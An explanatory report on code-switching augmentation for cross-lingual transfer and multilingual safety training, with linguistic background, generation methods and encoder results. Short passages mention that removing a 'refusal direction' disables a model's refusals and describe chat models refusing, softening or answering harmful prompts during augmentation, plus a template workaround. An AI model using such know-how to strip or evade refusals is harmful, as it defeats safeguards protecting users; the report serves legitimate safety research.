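# Code-switching data augmentation for cross-lingual transfer and multilingual safety training

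## What code-switching augmentation is and what it is meant to achieve

Code-switching augmentation is a technique for training multilingual language models. A program replaces some of the words or sentences in ordinary training text, usually English, with their equivalents in other languages and adds the result to the training data. Researchers hope the model will then apply what it learns from English examples to languages with few or no examples. They have mostly used the technique for tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. It is also relevant to safety, because chatbots learn to refuse dangerous requests mainly from English examples, while millions of people write in other languages or in a mixture.

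### How people mix languages

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages within one conversation, text or sentence, and it is ordinary in multilingual communities. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha et al., 2025) cites estimates that about 43% of the world's people are bilingual and another 13% trilingual. These figures are rough, and one source is a language-tutoring company, but the number of people who speak more than one language is in the billions.

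The following sentence is from *Igbo-English intrasentential codeswitching and the Matrix Language Frame model* (Ihemere, 2016). Ihemere recorded it in informal conversations among Igbo-English bilinguals in Port Harcourt, Nigeria. It means "They will stay for two weeks in Abuja."

| Spoken | ha | ga-anö | week | abüö | na | Abuja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word | they | will-stay | week | two | in | Abuja |

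Only "week" is English, and it behaves like an Igbo noun. It stands before the number and has no plural "-s", since Igbo nouns do not change form for number. Linguists call Igbo the matrix language of this sentence, which supplies the grammatical frame, and English the embedded language, which supplies the inserted words. The distinction is part of Carol Myers-Scotton's Matrix Language Frame model. A switch can also occur inside a word. In *Socio-psychological factors or grammatical structure?*, Myers-Scotton gives an example from Nairobi, "Ni-li-try ku-m-call" ("I tried to call her"), in which Swahili prefixes for person, tense and object attach to English verbs.

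Not every mixed sentence has a matrix language. *A Survey of Code-switching* (Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues, 2023) describes sentences whose first clause is entirely in English and whose next is entirely in Afrikaans, so neither language provides the grammar for the whole sentence. It adds that a single foreign word may be a borrowing, as "marketing" is in many languages, in which case using it doesn't show that the speaker knows the other language. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) explains that, strictly, "code-switching" means changing language between sentences and "code-mixing" means changing language within a clause, but many writers use the terms interchangeably. In its broad sense, "code-switching" covers both.

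### Multilingual models and the shortage of non-English examples

A multilingual model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages. mBERT, which appears often in the early research, was trained on Wikipedia pages in 104 languages. It splits text into word pieces from one vocabulary that all the languages share, passes them through 12 layers of computation, and produces a vector (a long list of numbers) for each piece and one for the whole text. mBERT and XLM-R are multilingual encoders, models that turn text into vectors and are used mainly for classification. Chatbots run on generative models, which also compute vectors internally but use them to write text piece by piece.

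To make an encoder perform a task, developers add a small classification layer and fine-tune the model, which means that they train it further on examples with the right answers attached. If $h$ is the vector for a review, the layer computes

$$c = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned from the labelled reviews and softmax turns the scores into a probability for each label. Somebody has to write those labels. For English and Chinese many labelled collections exist, while for most languages they are scarce. Hence the interest in zero-shot cross-lingual transfer: training on a task in one language and testing in another for which there were no labelled examples of the task. A developer might fine-tune on English reviews and apply the same $W$ and $b$ to Basque ones. "Zero" refers only to labelled examples, since the model will normally have seen plain Basque text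 before. The transfer succeeds if the vector of a positive Basque review falls where the layer, adjusted to English vectors, still puts it in the positive class.

Safety data have the same problem. Safety training fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built a typical data set for this purpose in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. Each item contains a harmful question, a refusal marked as preferred, and a compliant answer marked as rejected. Training then makes the refusal more probable relative to the compliant answer.

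Their data cover 12 European languages, which is unusual. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) catalogued 144 open safety data sets released by December 2024, of which 113 were entirely in English and ten entirely in Chinese. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each. Only six of the 144 consisted of model conversations written specifically for training, and very few contained natural exchanges with users. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis et al., 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and described a language gap that was still growing.

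Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, observe that the standard safety training methods depend on large annotated data sets, benchmarks and organised human feedback, and that many languages have none of these. Repeating the whole process for each lower-resource language (one with little text or labelled data available for training) is expensive and often impractical. Developers therefore have a strong reason to want English safety training to carry over to these languages.

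Measuring whether it does takes a few more terms. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that get an unsafe answer:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe answers}}{\text{harmful prompts}}.$$

A lower attack success rate is better, but a model that refused everything would score zero, so the rate means little without a measure of over-refusal. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, also count hedged answers to harmless questions. Researchers often use a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers, to decide what is unsafe. Krasnodębska and colleagues, for instance, used two guard models and a third model to settle disagreements. In multilingual work, a guard model that handles Latvian poorly will also make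 the measured attack success rate in Latvian inaccurate.

### The argument from shared contexts

Language models learn what a word means from the words around it. "Sincere" and "honest" appear in many of the same places in English text, so training gives them similar vectors. The German word "aufrichtig" also means "sincere", but it appears among German words. A multilingual model has some links between the two languages, mainly through shared word pieces and the shared network. However, each training sentence is normally in a single language, which *CoSDA-ML* (Qin, Ni and colleagues, 2020) describes as the main limitation of mBERT. Words with the same meaning could end up with inconsistent vectors because they never appeared in the same contexts during training.

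Their remedy was to put words from other languages into English sentences. One of their examples starts from an English review that describes something as "a very sincere work". The program replaces "very" with the Chinese "非常" and "sincere" with the German "aufrichtig", and leaves the other words and the review's label unchanged. "Aufrichtig" now has much the same neighbours that "sincere" had, and the model should still give the same output. During fine-tuning, the model makes smaller errors if it treats the two words alike, so each update to its parameters should move its representation of "aufrichtig" closer to that of "sincere". The program makes new random substitutions for every batch of training examples, so over many batches this happens with thousands of words in several languages.

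Code-switching augmentation requires only a bilingual dictionary. Other methods of aligning languages often need parallel text (the same content in two languages, matched sentence by sentence), which is hard to find for lower-resource languages. One round of training can also cover all the target languages.

The argument also applies before a model sees labels, while it is still learning to predict text. The pressure to treat a word and its translation alike then comes from the neighbouring words. The model has to give "work" a high probability after "a very aufrichtig", just as it does after "a very sincere". In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) apply the idea at this earlier stage. They use a large language model to insert switched words and sentences into the training text of small models, and test whether this aligns the languages within the models.

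Qin and colleagues offer the shared-context argument as an intuition, and it could fail in several ways. When a dictionary lists several translations of a word, their program picks one at random, so the replacement may have the wrong sense. The replacement may also be ungrammatical. A German writer would put "ein sehr aufrichtiges Werk", with an ending on the adjective, but the program inserts the bare dictionary form into English word order, so the model is exposed to a German word but learns almost nothing about German sentences.

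The most serious doubt about code-switching augmentation is which part of the model it changes. In a model like mBERT, each word piece starts with the same vector in every sentence, and later layers modify it according to the surrounding words. If training changes the starting vectors for "aufrichtig", the change also affects German text. But the later layers could instead learn how to handle a stray German word among English ones, in which case the model would improve on mixed sentences but not on German text.

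### From mixed text to safe behaviour

"Alignment" has two unrelated meanings in this literature, and Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024) call the term overloaded in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*. Representation alignment is the degree to which a model gives a text and its translation similar internal vectors. "Safety alignment", in papers on chatbots, means what this report calls safety training. A model can have either without the other. An encoder can have closely matched vectors for English and Thai but no ability to refuse harmful requests, and a chatbot may reliably refuse them in English even though its English and Thai vectors have little in common.

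Hämmerl and colleagues give representation alignment a precise form. Let $u_i$ be the vector of an English sentence, $v_i$ the vector of its German translation, and $s$ a measure of similarity, commonly the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Weak alignment requires that

$$s(u_i, v_i) > \max_{j \neq i} s(u_i, v_j),$$

so that the English sentence is closer to its own translation than to any other German sentence. Strong alignment requires in addition that the translation be closer than any other English sentence. "The dog barked" would have to lie nearer to its German version than to "The dog slept". Researchers can then report the share of sentence pairs that pass.

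The case for using mixed text in safety work assumes that training on it aligns representations across languages, that aligned representations transfer task skill from one language to another, and that they transfer safety behaviour as well. Achieving one of these effects does not guarantee the next, and a later one can occur without an earlier one.

A better task score is weak evidence that code-switching augmentation has aligned a model's representations across languages, so researchers have to measure alignment separately. If a model classifies Basque reviews better after training on English text mixed with foreign words, its English and Basque vectors may have moved closer together. The foreign words may also have acted as noise that stopped the classifier from relying on a handful of English words, which could help in Basque without any change in alignment.

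Transfer can also work between languages whose vectors look rather different. Cosine similarity takes in every coordinate of a vector, but a classification layer can give weight to a few directions and ignore the rest. Hämmerl and colleagues therefore propose a second definition of alignment, under which transfer should succeed if some projection of the vectors makes task-relevant features outweigh language-specific ones and the classification layer finds that projection. Strong alignment implies that such a projection exists, but one can also exist without it. Since the layer may fail to find the projection, good alignment can still go with poor transfer. *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment* (2024) includes the same caution, and *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) adds that the relationship between alignment and transfer is often weak in models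 that generate text, the kind used in chatbots.

Transferring safety across languages requires more than transferring a classification, but there is a plausible mechanism for it. Researchers can compute a "refusal direction" inside a model by subtracting its average internal vector for harmless instructions from its average for harmful ones. Removing that direction from the model's computations disables its refusals. If a harmful request in Hausa shifted the model's internal vector in the same direction as its English translation does, English refusal training might work in Hausa with no Hausa examples. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a method built on a related hope. It adds a training objective that makes the vectors for different languages point the same way, and it doesn't require anyone to write example answers in the target languages.

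But the model could represent the Hausa request accurately and still not refuse, if safety training had tied refusal to features specific to English. It could also refuse in a language the user did not ask for or expect, which is called language confusion. And matching Hausa vectors to English ones cannot teach the model to warn about harms that the English data never covered. For example, Lemofouet and colleagues mention a model that recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as though they were safe.

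### Four kinds of test text

Whether augmentation "works" depends heavily on the text in the test. A mixed text made by a program or a model is a synthetic mix, and one written or spoken by multilingual people is a natural mix. Together with the source of the training data, this gives four conditions:

- Mixes from the same generator as the training data. If the training program swapped 40% of the words using a certain dictionary, so did the program that made the test. This is the easiest condition, and a model can do well in it by getting used to the quirks of one program.
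- Mixes from another generator, for example sentences written by a large language model when the training mixes came from a dictionary. Success here means that the model has learned something about mixed text beyond one recipe.
- Natural mixes. Here the model meets "Ni-li-try", Hindi in Latin letters with no settled spelling, and switches that speakers make for social reasons.
- Monolingual non-English text, such as a request written entirely in Swahili. No English words remain to help the model.

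Natural mixes need their own condition, even though language models now write fairly convincing ones. *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs* (2025) reports that model-written mixes largely follow natural switching patterns but tend to give the same word in both languages, side by side. The paper suggests that this may help in training, because the repetition works like a built-in dictionary. In a test it is a drawback, because real users seldom translate their own words, and a model that relies on the repetition will do worse without it.

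The four conditions cannot be ranked so that passing a harder one implies passing the easier ones. A model trained on plenty of Swahili might handle the pure language well but make mistakes when a speaker attaches Swahili prefixes to English verbs. Another might use the surrounding English to work out Swahili words in an English sentence, and fail when the whole request is in Swahili.

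## How code-switched training text is made

A program that makes synthetic mixes needs a rule for choosing which words to change and a source for the replacements. The simplest programs handle one word at a time, while more elaborate ones take the whole sentence into account. An example shows the difference, with French as the embedded language:

> The children sat on the bank and watched the white boats.

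"Bank" here means the side of a river. A French translation is "Les enfants étaient assis sur la rive et regardaient les bateaux blancs."

### Random dictionary replacement

If the program happens to pick "bank", "watched" and "white" and swaps in their dictionary translations, the result may be:

> The children sat on the banque and regarder the blanc boats.

All three replacements are faulty. "Banque" means a bank that holds money. Dictionaries list verbs in their base form, so "regarder" ("to watch") loses the past tense. "Blanc" is singular although there are several boats, and French puts this adjective after its noun.

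Better software can fix some of this. In *The Impact of Code-switched Synthetic Data Quality is Task Dependent*, Hamed, Vu and Habash (2025) put English words into Egyptian Arabic sentences, using translations from a program that analyses each Arabic word's form and uses context to choose among its possible meanings. But a dictionary doesn't show which words to replace, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*.

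### Swapping aligned words

A full translation solves the problem of word sense, because the translator has already chosen "rive" over "banque". The program takes the translation from parallel text or a translation system. A second program, called a word aligner, then links each English word to its French counterpart. Some aligners learn the links from statistics over many sentence pairs, and newer ones compare the vectors that a multilingual encoder gives to the words. Finally, the program swaps the chosen English words for the French words linked to them:

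> The children sat on the rive and regardaient the blancs boats.

The senses and endings are now right, but "blancs boats" still puts the French adjective before the noun, as in English. Alignment can also introduce errors. For example, "sat" corresponds to two French words, "étaient assis", and an aligner that linked it only to "assis" would lose the auxiliary verb.

The words to swap can be chosen at random, by part of speech, or with a trained model. Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, compared swapping a random 20% or so of the aligned words with swapping only nouns, which bilingual speakers often borrow. Hamed and colleagues trained a model to choose the words. They had a corpus of Egyptians mixing Arabic and English in speech, with an English translation of each sentence, and marked the words in the translation that the speaker had actually said in English. They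 fine-tuned mBERT to recognise such words, then used it to choose which words to swap in other sentences. This gives more plausible mixes, but it requires natural mixed text, which most language pairs lack.

### Grammatical constraints

The equivalence constraint, which the linguist Shana Poplack proposed around 1980, allows a switch only where the word orders of both languages agree. A simplified version is easy to check on aligned sentences. A switch after the first $i$ English words is allowed if, for some $j$, those words correspond exactly to the first $j$ French words. In the example, "The children sat on the bank and watched the" matches everything up to "les", so a switch is possible there. After "white" it isn't, because the next French word after "les" is "bateaux". The program can swap the whole phrase or leave it alone:

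> The children sat on la rive and watched the bateaux blancs.

Each fragment is now grammatical in its own language. The switches may still be unnatural, because the constraint doesn't account for why a speaker would switch to French to mention the riverbank and then immediately return to English.

The constraint can also exclude sentences that people say. In the Igbo-English sentence that Ihemere recorded, the English noun "week" comes before the Igbo word for "two". English puts the number first, so the two languages' word orders differ at the switch, and a strict program would reject the sentence unless it treated "week" as a borrowing. Gupta and colleagues describe a companion rule, the free morpheme constraint, which forbids a switch between a word's root and a prefix or ending. The Nairobi sentence "Ni-li-try ku-m-call" breaks this rule twice. *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under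 the Lens* (2025) also warns that the equivalence constraint may impose rigid switching patterns.

Full implementations analyse both sentences into trees of phrases and match the trees. Li and Murray (2022) object in *Language Agnostic Code-Mixing Data Augmentation by Predicting Linguistic Patterns* that this assumes the two trees are similar, which they often aren't in distant language pairs. Matching also reduces the amount of text produced. Hamed and colleagues started from 309,000 sentence pairs. Judging by the sizes of their training sets, dictionary replacement produced about 240,000 mixed sentences, the equivalence constraint about 142,000, and a program based on the Matrix Language Frame model about 98,000.

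### Prompting a large language model

A large language model can translate, choose and swap in one step. In *CodeMixBench*, Yang and Chai (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a sentence and its translation. They asked it to replace random words or phrases in the sentence with the matching parts of the translation, and to list its replacements. A program can then use the list to label each word's language, even when both languages use the same alphabet.

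Yang and Chai present their method as an application of the equivalence constraint. However, the prompt they print contains no grammatical rule, so any respect for word order must come from the model's own habits. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, criticise the lack of a grammatical condition and test prompts that do include one. They had GPT-5.2 mix English quiz questions with other languages in four ways:

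- random replacement of words or phrases, up to half of the text;
- "selective" switching, in which the prompt asks for natural, fluent text with the same meaning;
- natural switching that keeps English grammar;
- natural switching that keeps the other language's grammar.

Mohamed and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two steps. The model first rewrote a sentence with gaps at possible switch points, then, in a separate request, filled each gap with a fitting word from the translation.

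Supplying the translation makes the task easier, because the model only has to choose among words it has been given. Wang and colleagues found that the strongest models of the time struggled to produce word-level mixes from monolingual text alone, but they report this from experience, without figures, and the finding is now dated. GPT-5.2 worked from the English questions without translations, and native speakers gave its mixes average scores between 3.98 and 4.45 out of 5 for preserving meaning, depending on the prompt. For Toba Batak, an Indonesian language with little text online, no prompt scored above 2.71. Working without a translation therefore seems to be a problem mainly for lower-resource languages, where developers most need augmentation.

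Models also need skill in choosing language switches that suit the context. *CSWBench* (2026) tested twelve models on this in creative writing and found meaningful but uneven competence.

### Training a smaller generator

Calling a large commercial model for every sentence becomes expensive when the training text runs to billions of words. Wang and colleagues therefore used one to teach a smaller model, in a method they call SynCS:

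1. They collected about 15,500 sentence pairs linking English with Chinese, Romanian or Bengali.
2. GPT-4o-mini turned each pair into mixes, with either language as the base and with the second language's words either replacing the originals or following them in brackets. This gave 62,000 examples.
3. They removed one of the two sentences from each instruction, leaving a single-language sentence as the input and the mix as the desired output.
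4. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on these examples.

The third step matters most. GPT-4o-mini had the translation to copy from, but the small model must learn to produce the mix without it, so it can then process any document. It will also learn GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, and its Bengali is limited by what it learned in earlier training and from 3,604 Bengali-English pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute the modest gains in their lower-resource language to low-quality mixes and low-quality ordinary text.

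Hamed and colleagues instead used their recorded conversations, along with ordinary parallel text, to train a translation system that turns English into mixed Arabic and English. This method, called back-translation, can pick up switching habits that no rule describes, though only about 2,200 of the training sentences from those conversations were mixed.

### Choosing the form of the mix

Wang and colleagues distinguish four forms of code-switched text, according to whether the mix affects words or whole sentences and whether the second language replaces the original text or explains it. At the word level, "We watched a dragon dance" becomes either "We watched a 舞龙" or "We watched a dragon dance (舞龙)". At the sentence level, the program translates a sentence within an English document and either substitutes the translation or places it in brackets after the original.

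Sentence-level mixing is easier to do well because an ordinary translation system is enough and each sentence stays grammatical. It also exposes the model to real French word order. However, "rive" is then surrounded by French words, so the model must link it to "bank" through the surrounding sentences. The shared-context argument for word replacement therefore applies less directly.

Brackets are safer when the translation may be wrong, because the original words remain and a sentiment or safety label still fits them. But a model can then predict or classify the text from the English words while largely ignoring the French. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why replacement in English documents helped Chinese more than brackets did in their pretraining experiments.

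A program can also use several embedded languages at once, as CoSDA-ML did, but this produces sentences that hardly anybody would write. For a model meant for Hindi-English users, mixing only those two languages is closer to real use.

In 2022, Li and Murray replaced English words with a constant, meaningless placeholder instead of words from a second language. They then fine-tuned mBERT on this text together with a small amount of natural mixed text. Sentiment classification of natural mixed text still improved, with a relative gain of up to 7.73% for English-Malayalam. A placeholder cannot teach a model what any Malayalam word means, so some of the benefit of mixed training text must come from getting used to interruptions. This makes the gains reported for other methods harder to interpret.

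### How much to replace

Many programs copy the amount of mixing from real speech. Hamed and colleagues replaced 19% of the words because that was the share in their natural Arabic-English data. Li and Murray likewise used a natural corpus to set the probability of replacing a word.

The share of replaced words leaves out how often the language changes. Winata and colleagues measure this with the switch-point fraction, which for a text of $N$ words with $P$ changes of language is

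$$\mathrm{SPF} = \frac{P}{N-1}.$$

Researchers also use a Code-Mixing Index, but its definition varies. If $m$ is the number of words in the most frequent language, and every word belongs to one language or the other, Li and Murray's version is

$$\mathrm{CMI}_1 = 100\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right),$$

and that of Winata and colleagues also counts the switches:

$$\mathrm{CMI}_2 = \frac{N-m+P}{N}.$$

Applied to the riverbank sentence, which has 11 words, the measures give these results:

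| Method | French words | Switches | SPF | CMI₁ | CMI₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary replacement | 3 | 6 | 0.60 | 27 | 0.82 |
| Swapping aligned words | 3 | 6 | 0.60 | 27 | 0.82 |
| Equivalence constraint | 4 | 3 | 0.30 | 36 | 0.64 |

The constrained sentence contains more French but half as many switches, because its French words come in pairs. It is the most mixed of the three by one index and the least mixed by the other, so index values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula. All the measures also give the first two rows the same values, although one row has "banque" and the other has "rive".

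### How good the mixes are

Native speakers are the best judges of whether a mix is natural, and they rated GPT-5.2's mixes much higher when the non-English grammar was kept. Winata and colleagues report an average of 3.88 out of 5 for those mixes and 2.99 for mixes that kept English grammar. Mixes from the random and selective prompts scored in between. The contrast was sharpest in French, where mixes with English grammar scored 1.09 for naturalness but 4.89 for meaning.

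Replacing words in English training text leaves English as the matrix language, so it tends to produce the kind of mix that speakers found least natural.

Hamed and colleagues also tested whether naturalness helps a model learn, using two tasks with real Egyptian conversations. The first task was translating mixed Arabic-English sentences into English, and the methods whose output human raters found more natural also gave better translations, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.97 in two training set-ups. Back-translation helped most, and dictionary replacement made the system worse than using no synthetic data.

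The second task was speech recognition, where even dictionary replacement helped. It cut the word error rate on mixed sentences from 34.4% to 33.1%, while back-translation, the best method, cut it to 32.4%. The correlations between naturalness and error rate in the two set-ups were 0.19 and −0.56, and neither was statistically significant. Hamed and colleagues conclude that quality matters less for this task. But they compared only six methods in one set-up and eight in the other, which is too few to rule out a benefit from natural text. The negative correlation points towards such a benefit, since it means that more natural text tended to go with fewer errors.

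The difference between the tasks makes sense given how each used the text. In speech recognition, the synthetic mixes trained only a component that ranks possible transcripts by how likely their word sequences are. In translation, each mix had to mean the same as the English sentence paired with it, so a wrong word taught the system a false translation.

In safety training, each prompt has a label or a target answer that must still fit after some of the prompt's words are replaced with words from another language. For example, a dictionary could translate "shot" in the harmless question "How do I get a good shot of my dog?" as "tir", French for the firing of a gun. The mixed prompt would keep its harmless label and its answer about photography, and enough such errors could teach a model to help with requests that read as violent.

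Filtering can catch some errors before training. Gupta and colleagues recommend it, citing evidence that a small filtered set can work better than a larger unfiltered one. Yang and Chai discarded sentences with too little mixing, sentences whose vectors had a similarity below 0.8 to those of the originals, and sentences that GPT-4 Turbo rated poor for coherence, naturalness or readability. The similarity filter may miss a single wrong sense in a long sentence, since one word changes the vector only slightly.

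In the third filter, GPT-4 Turbo grades its own output. Yang and Chai report 91.4% agreement with human reviewers, but they calculate agreement from the average difference between scores on a three-point scale. If a reviewer gives a sentence three 3s and the model gives it two 3s and a 2, that still counts as 89% agreement. *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* found that a model judge rated generated mixes higher than human raters did. Mohamed and colleagues found that GPT-4o preferred Claude's two-step mixes to aligned swaps for every language, but for the same reason this is weak evidence that bilingual readers would agree. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, is not a reliable substitute for human raters either. Hamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between it and naturalness.

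### Harmful prompts

Harmful prompts are harder to code-switch than reviews or quiz questions because the developer must give them to a chat model that has had its own safety training. The model may refuse the task, even though the developer only wants the wording changed. It may also soften the prompt, or answer it instead of code-switching it. A model used to grade the code-switched prompts can fail in the same ways.

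When a chat model refuses to mix languages in a harmful prompt, the refusal is easy to spot if somebody checks for it. Refusals still distort the data. The model is likely to refuse the most plainly dangerous prompts most often, so the finished set will have too few of the cases that matter most. Prompts that the model softens are harder to find, because they look like successful mixes and keep their "harmful" label. Developers who use a chat model this way should therefore count its refusals by type of harm and compare a sample of the mixed prompts with the originals.

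Dictionaries and word aligners have no safety training, so they process harmful sentences like any others. Translation services generally do too. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2024) used Google Translate to translate English safety test sets into eight other languages. To avoid refusals from a chat model, a developer can mix languages in a harmless template and insert the harmful terms afterwards. Chat models do not always refuse, however. The same study used test prompts that Haneul Yoo and colleagues had made by having GPT-4 merge versions of a harmful question in several languages into one.

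## Fine-tuning experiments on multilingual encoders

Dictionary replacement became a standard technique between 2019 and 2024, when most research on cross-lingual transfer used multilingual encoders such as mBERT and XLM-R. The encoder results are dated, since chatbots now run on much larger generative models. They are still useful because researchers tried the technique on many tasks and languages, and nearly always tested it on monolingual non-English text.

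### Swapping the words that matter most

Some early work concerned dialogue systems that set alarms or find restaurants. Such a system has to detect the user's intent, such as setting an alarm, and fill "slots" with details like the day. In *Attention-Informed Mixed-Language Training for Zero-shot Cross-lingual Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Liu, Winata and colleagues (2019) reasoned that a few words carry most of this information, so developers need to translate only those words.

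To find them, they trained a network on English utterances. It computes a vector $h_i$ for each word and a weight

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(h_i \cdot w)}{\sum_j \exp(h_j \cdot w)},$$

where $w$ is learned in training. The weighted sum of the word vectors then represents the whole utterance. Liu and colleagues took the word with the largest weight in each training utterance, kept the words that came up most often, and looked up their translations. They replaced those words throughout the English training text, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on utterances entirely in the target language.

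With mBERT supplying the word vectors, just twenty word pairs raised intent accuracy from 73.7% to 86.5% in Spanish and from 28.2% to 70.6% in Thai. The choice of words mattered, since twenty words chosen by crowd workers raised accuracy only to 77.5% in Spanish and 52.3% in Thai.

To check whether the network had only memorised the twenty swapped Spanish words, Liu and colleagues removed every Spanish test sentence that contained one of them. The network still did much better than one trained on English alone. For example, the training mixes included "configurar" ("to set"), and the network also gave a high weight to "establecer", a synonym that never appeared in training. The two words already had similar vectors, so what the network learned about one carried over to the other.

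### CoSDA-ML

The attention-based method needs a trained English model before it can start, and a separate training run for each target language. In CoSDA-ML, Qin and colleagues dropped both requirements by choosing words at random and mixing many languages at once. Their program has two settings, a sentence probability $\alpha$ and a word probability $\beta$. For each batch of labelled English examples, it works as follows:

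1. For each sentence, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below $\alpha$, select the sentence for mixing. Otherwise leave it in English.
2. For each word of a selected sentence, draw another random number, and mark the word for replacement if the number is below $\beta$.
3. For each marked word, pick one of the target languages at random.
4. Look the word up in the dictionary for that language and pick one of the listed translations at random.
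5. Keep the original label and fine-tune the encoder on the batch.

If the dictionaries cover a share $c$ of the words, and words without an entry stay in English, the expected share of replaced words is $\alpha\beta c$. Qin and colleagues tried $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from 0.4 to 1, so their mixes could replace far more words than natural code-switching does. They kept the version of each model that did best on English development data, so no labelled examples in the target languages influenced the choice.

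CoSDA-ML was tested on five tasks in 19 languages. The table gives a selection of the results for mBERT. XNLI tests natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both missed items and false alarms.

| Task | Test language | mBERT | With CoSDA-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, accuracy | average of 15 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
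| XNLI, accuracy | Hindi | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| XNLI, accuracy | Swahili | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| Document classification, accuracy | average of 8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Document classification, accuracy | Japanese | 56.5 | 73.7 |
| Sentiment in two classes, F1 | Basque | 73.1 | 85.7 |
| Dialogue tracking, joint goal accuracy | German | 15.0 | 63.2 |
| Slot filling, F1 | Spanish | 51.7 | 80.4 |
| Slot filling, F1 | Thai | 10.6 | 37.3 |

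All the test texts were monolingual, so training on synthetic code-switched text improved performance on ordinary German, Japanese and Basque. This is the best early evidence that the benefits extend to text that doesn't resemble the augmented data.

Joint goal accuracy on German dialogue rose fourfold, from 15.0% to 63.2%, while accuracy on single slots showed a smaller but still large improvement, from 57.6% to 83.0%. Most of the difference between these gains comes from the scoring, because joint goal accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the system gets the food, the price range and the area all right. If errors in the three slots were independent, the single-slot figures would give joint accuracies of about $0.576^3 = 19\%$ and $0.830^3 = 57\%$, not far from the reported ones.

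Qin and colleagues also compared generating fresh mixes for every batch with generating them once and reusing them throughout training. For Spanish, fixed mixes gave an intent accuracy of 92.8% and a slot F1 of 75.2, against 94.8% and 80.4 with fresh mixes. For Thai, slot F1 was 28.1 with fixed mixes and 37.3 with fresh ones. Fixed mixes provided most of the gain from mixing, and the extra variety helped more with labelling individual words than with classifying whole utterances. Developers who pay for a large language model to write each mix will usually have to reuse the mixes, which is a real drawback of the more elaborate generators.

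### Languages that are absent from the mix

CoSDA-ML's dictionaries included the test languages, so the encoder had seen words from those languages attached to English labels, which arguably gave it some supervision in them. Krishnan, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Multilingual Code-Switching for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Intent Prediction and Slot Filling*, removed this advantage by excluding all eight test languages from the code-switched data. They also had a practical reason to do this, since the language of messages sent after a disaster may not be known in advance.

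Krishnan et al. (2021) took a dataset of English questions about flights and used Google Translate to translate parts of each question into randomly chosen languages, making five mixed versions of each. Average intent accuracy across the eight unseen languages rose from 84.4% to 87.9%, and slot F1 rose from 89.4 to 91.0. Intent accuracy rose from 73.5% to 85.4% in Hindi and from 71.1% to 78.0% in Turkish. The changes in Spanish and German were not significant, since both were already at about 95% and had little room to improve.

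Mixing can therefore help with a language that contributes no words to the training data. However, the mix still included languages related to the test languages, and these turned out to be useful. When Krishnan and colleagues mixed in one language family at a time, always leaving out the test language, Romance languages helped Spanish most and Germanic languages helped German most. Chinese and Japanese were exceptions, as Turkic languages helped them most.

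The experiment also casts some doubt on the argument from shared contexts, which holds that a foreign word must appear among English words for the model to link the two. When Krishnan and colleagues trained a model for intent alone, average intent accuracy was 85.9% with word-by-word translation, 87.1% with phrase-by-phrase translation, and 86.0% with whole-sentence translation, which leaves no mixing within a sentence. The English-only model scored 83.2%, so most of the benefit came from training on labelled text in several languages, whether or not individual sentences were mixed.

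Models trained on questions translated into the test language did better still, averaging 91.0%, but this required knowing the target language and training a separate model for each one. Translation had no such advantage over phrase-level mixing in Haitian Creole. Krishnan and colleagues trained models on English disaster tweets and tested them on 520 Creole tweets from the Haiti earthquake. The task was to separate requests for help from other messages. Accuracy was 56.1% with English training data, 62.6% with translated data and 63.2% with phrase-level mixes. With only two classes, even the best of these models would misclassify a large share of the requests.

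### Mixing without a dictionary

Some languages have no usable dictionary. *Self-Augmentation Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Wang, Huang et al., 2023) presents SALT, a method that uses mBERT itself to generate the replacements. mBERT was originally trained to predict hidden words from their context. SALT gives it an English sentence with no words hidden and, at each position, selects the most probable word from a list of common French, German or Spanish words. If that word's probability is above a threshold, it replaces the English word.

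During fine-tuning, SALT also blends the starting vectors of the original and the replacement. If $h_s$ is the vector for the English word and $h_t$ the one for its substitute, the encoder receives

$$h = r \cdot h_s + (1-r) \cdot h_t,$$

with a new random number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. The encoder thus trains on points between the two languages as well as on the words themselves.

SALT raised mBERT's XNLI accuracy by about one point, to an average of 66.8%, while CoSDA-ML reached 69.7% using dictionaries. SALT's smaller gain is unsurprising, because a model can extract only the word links it already has.

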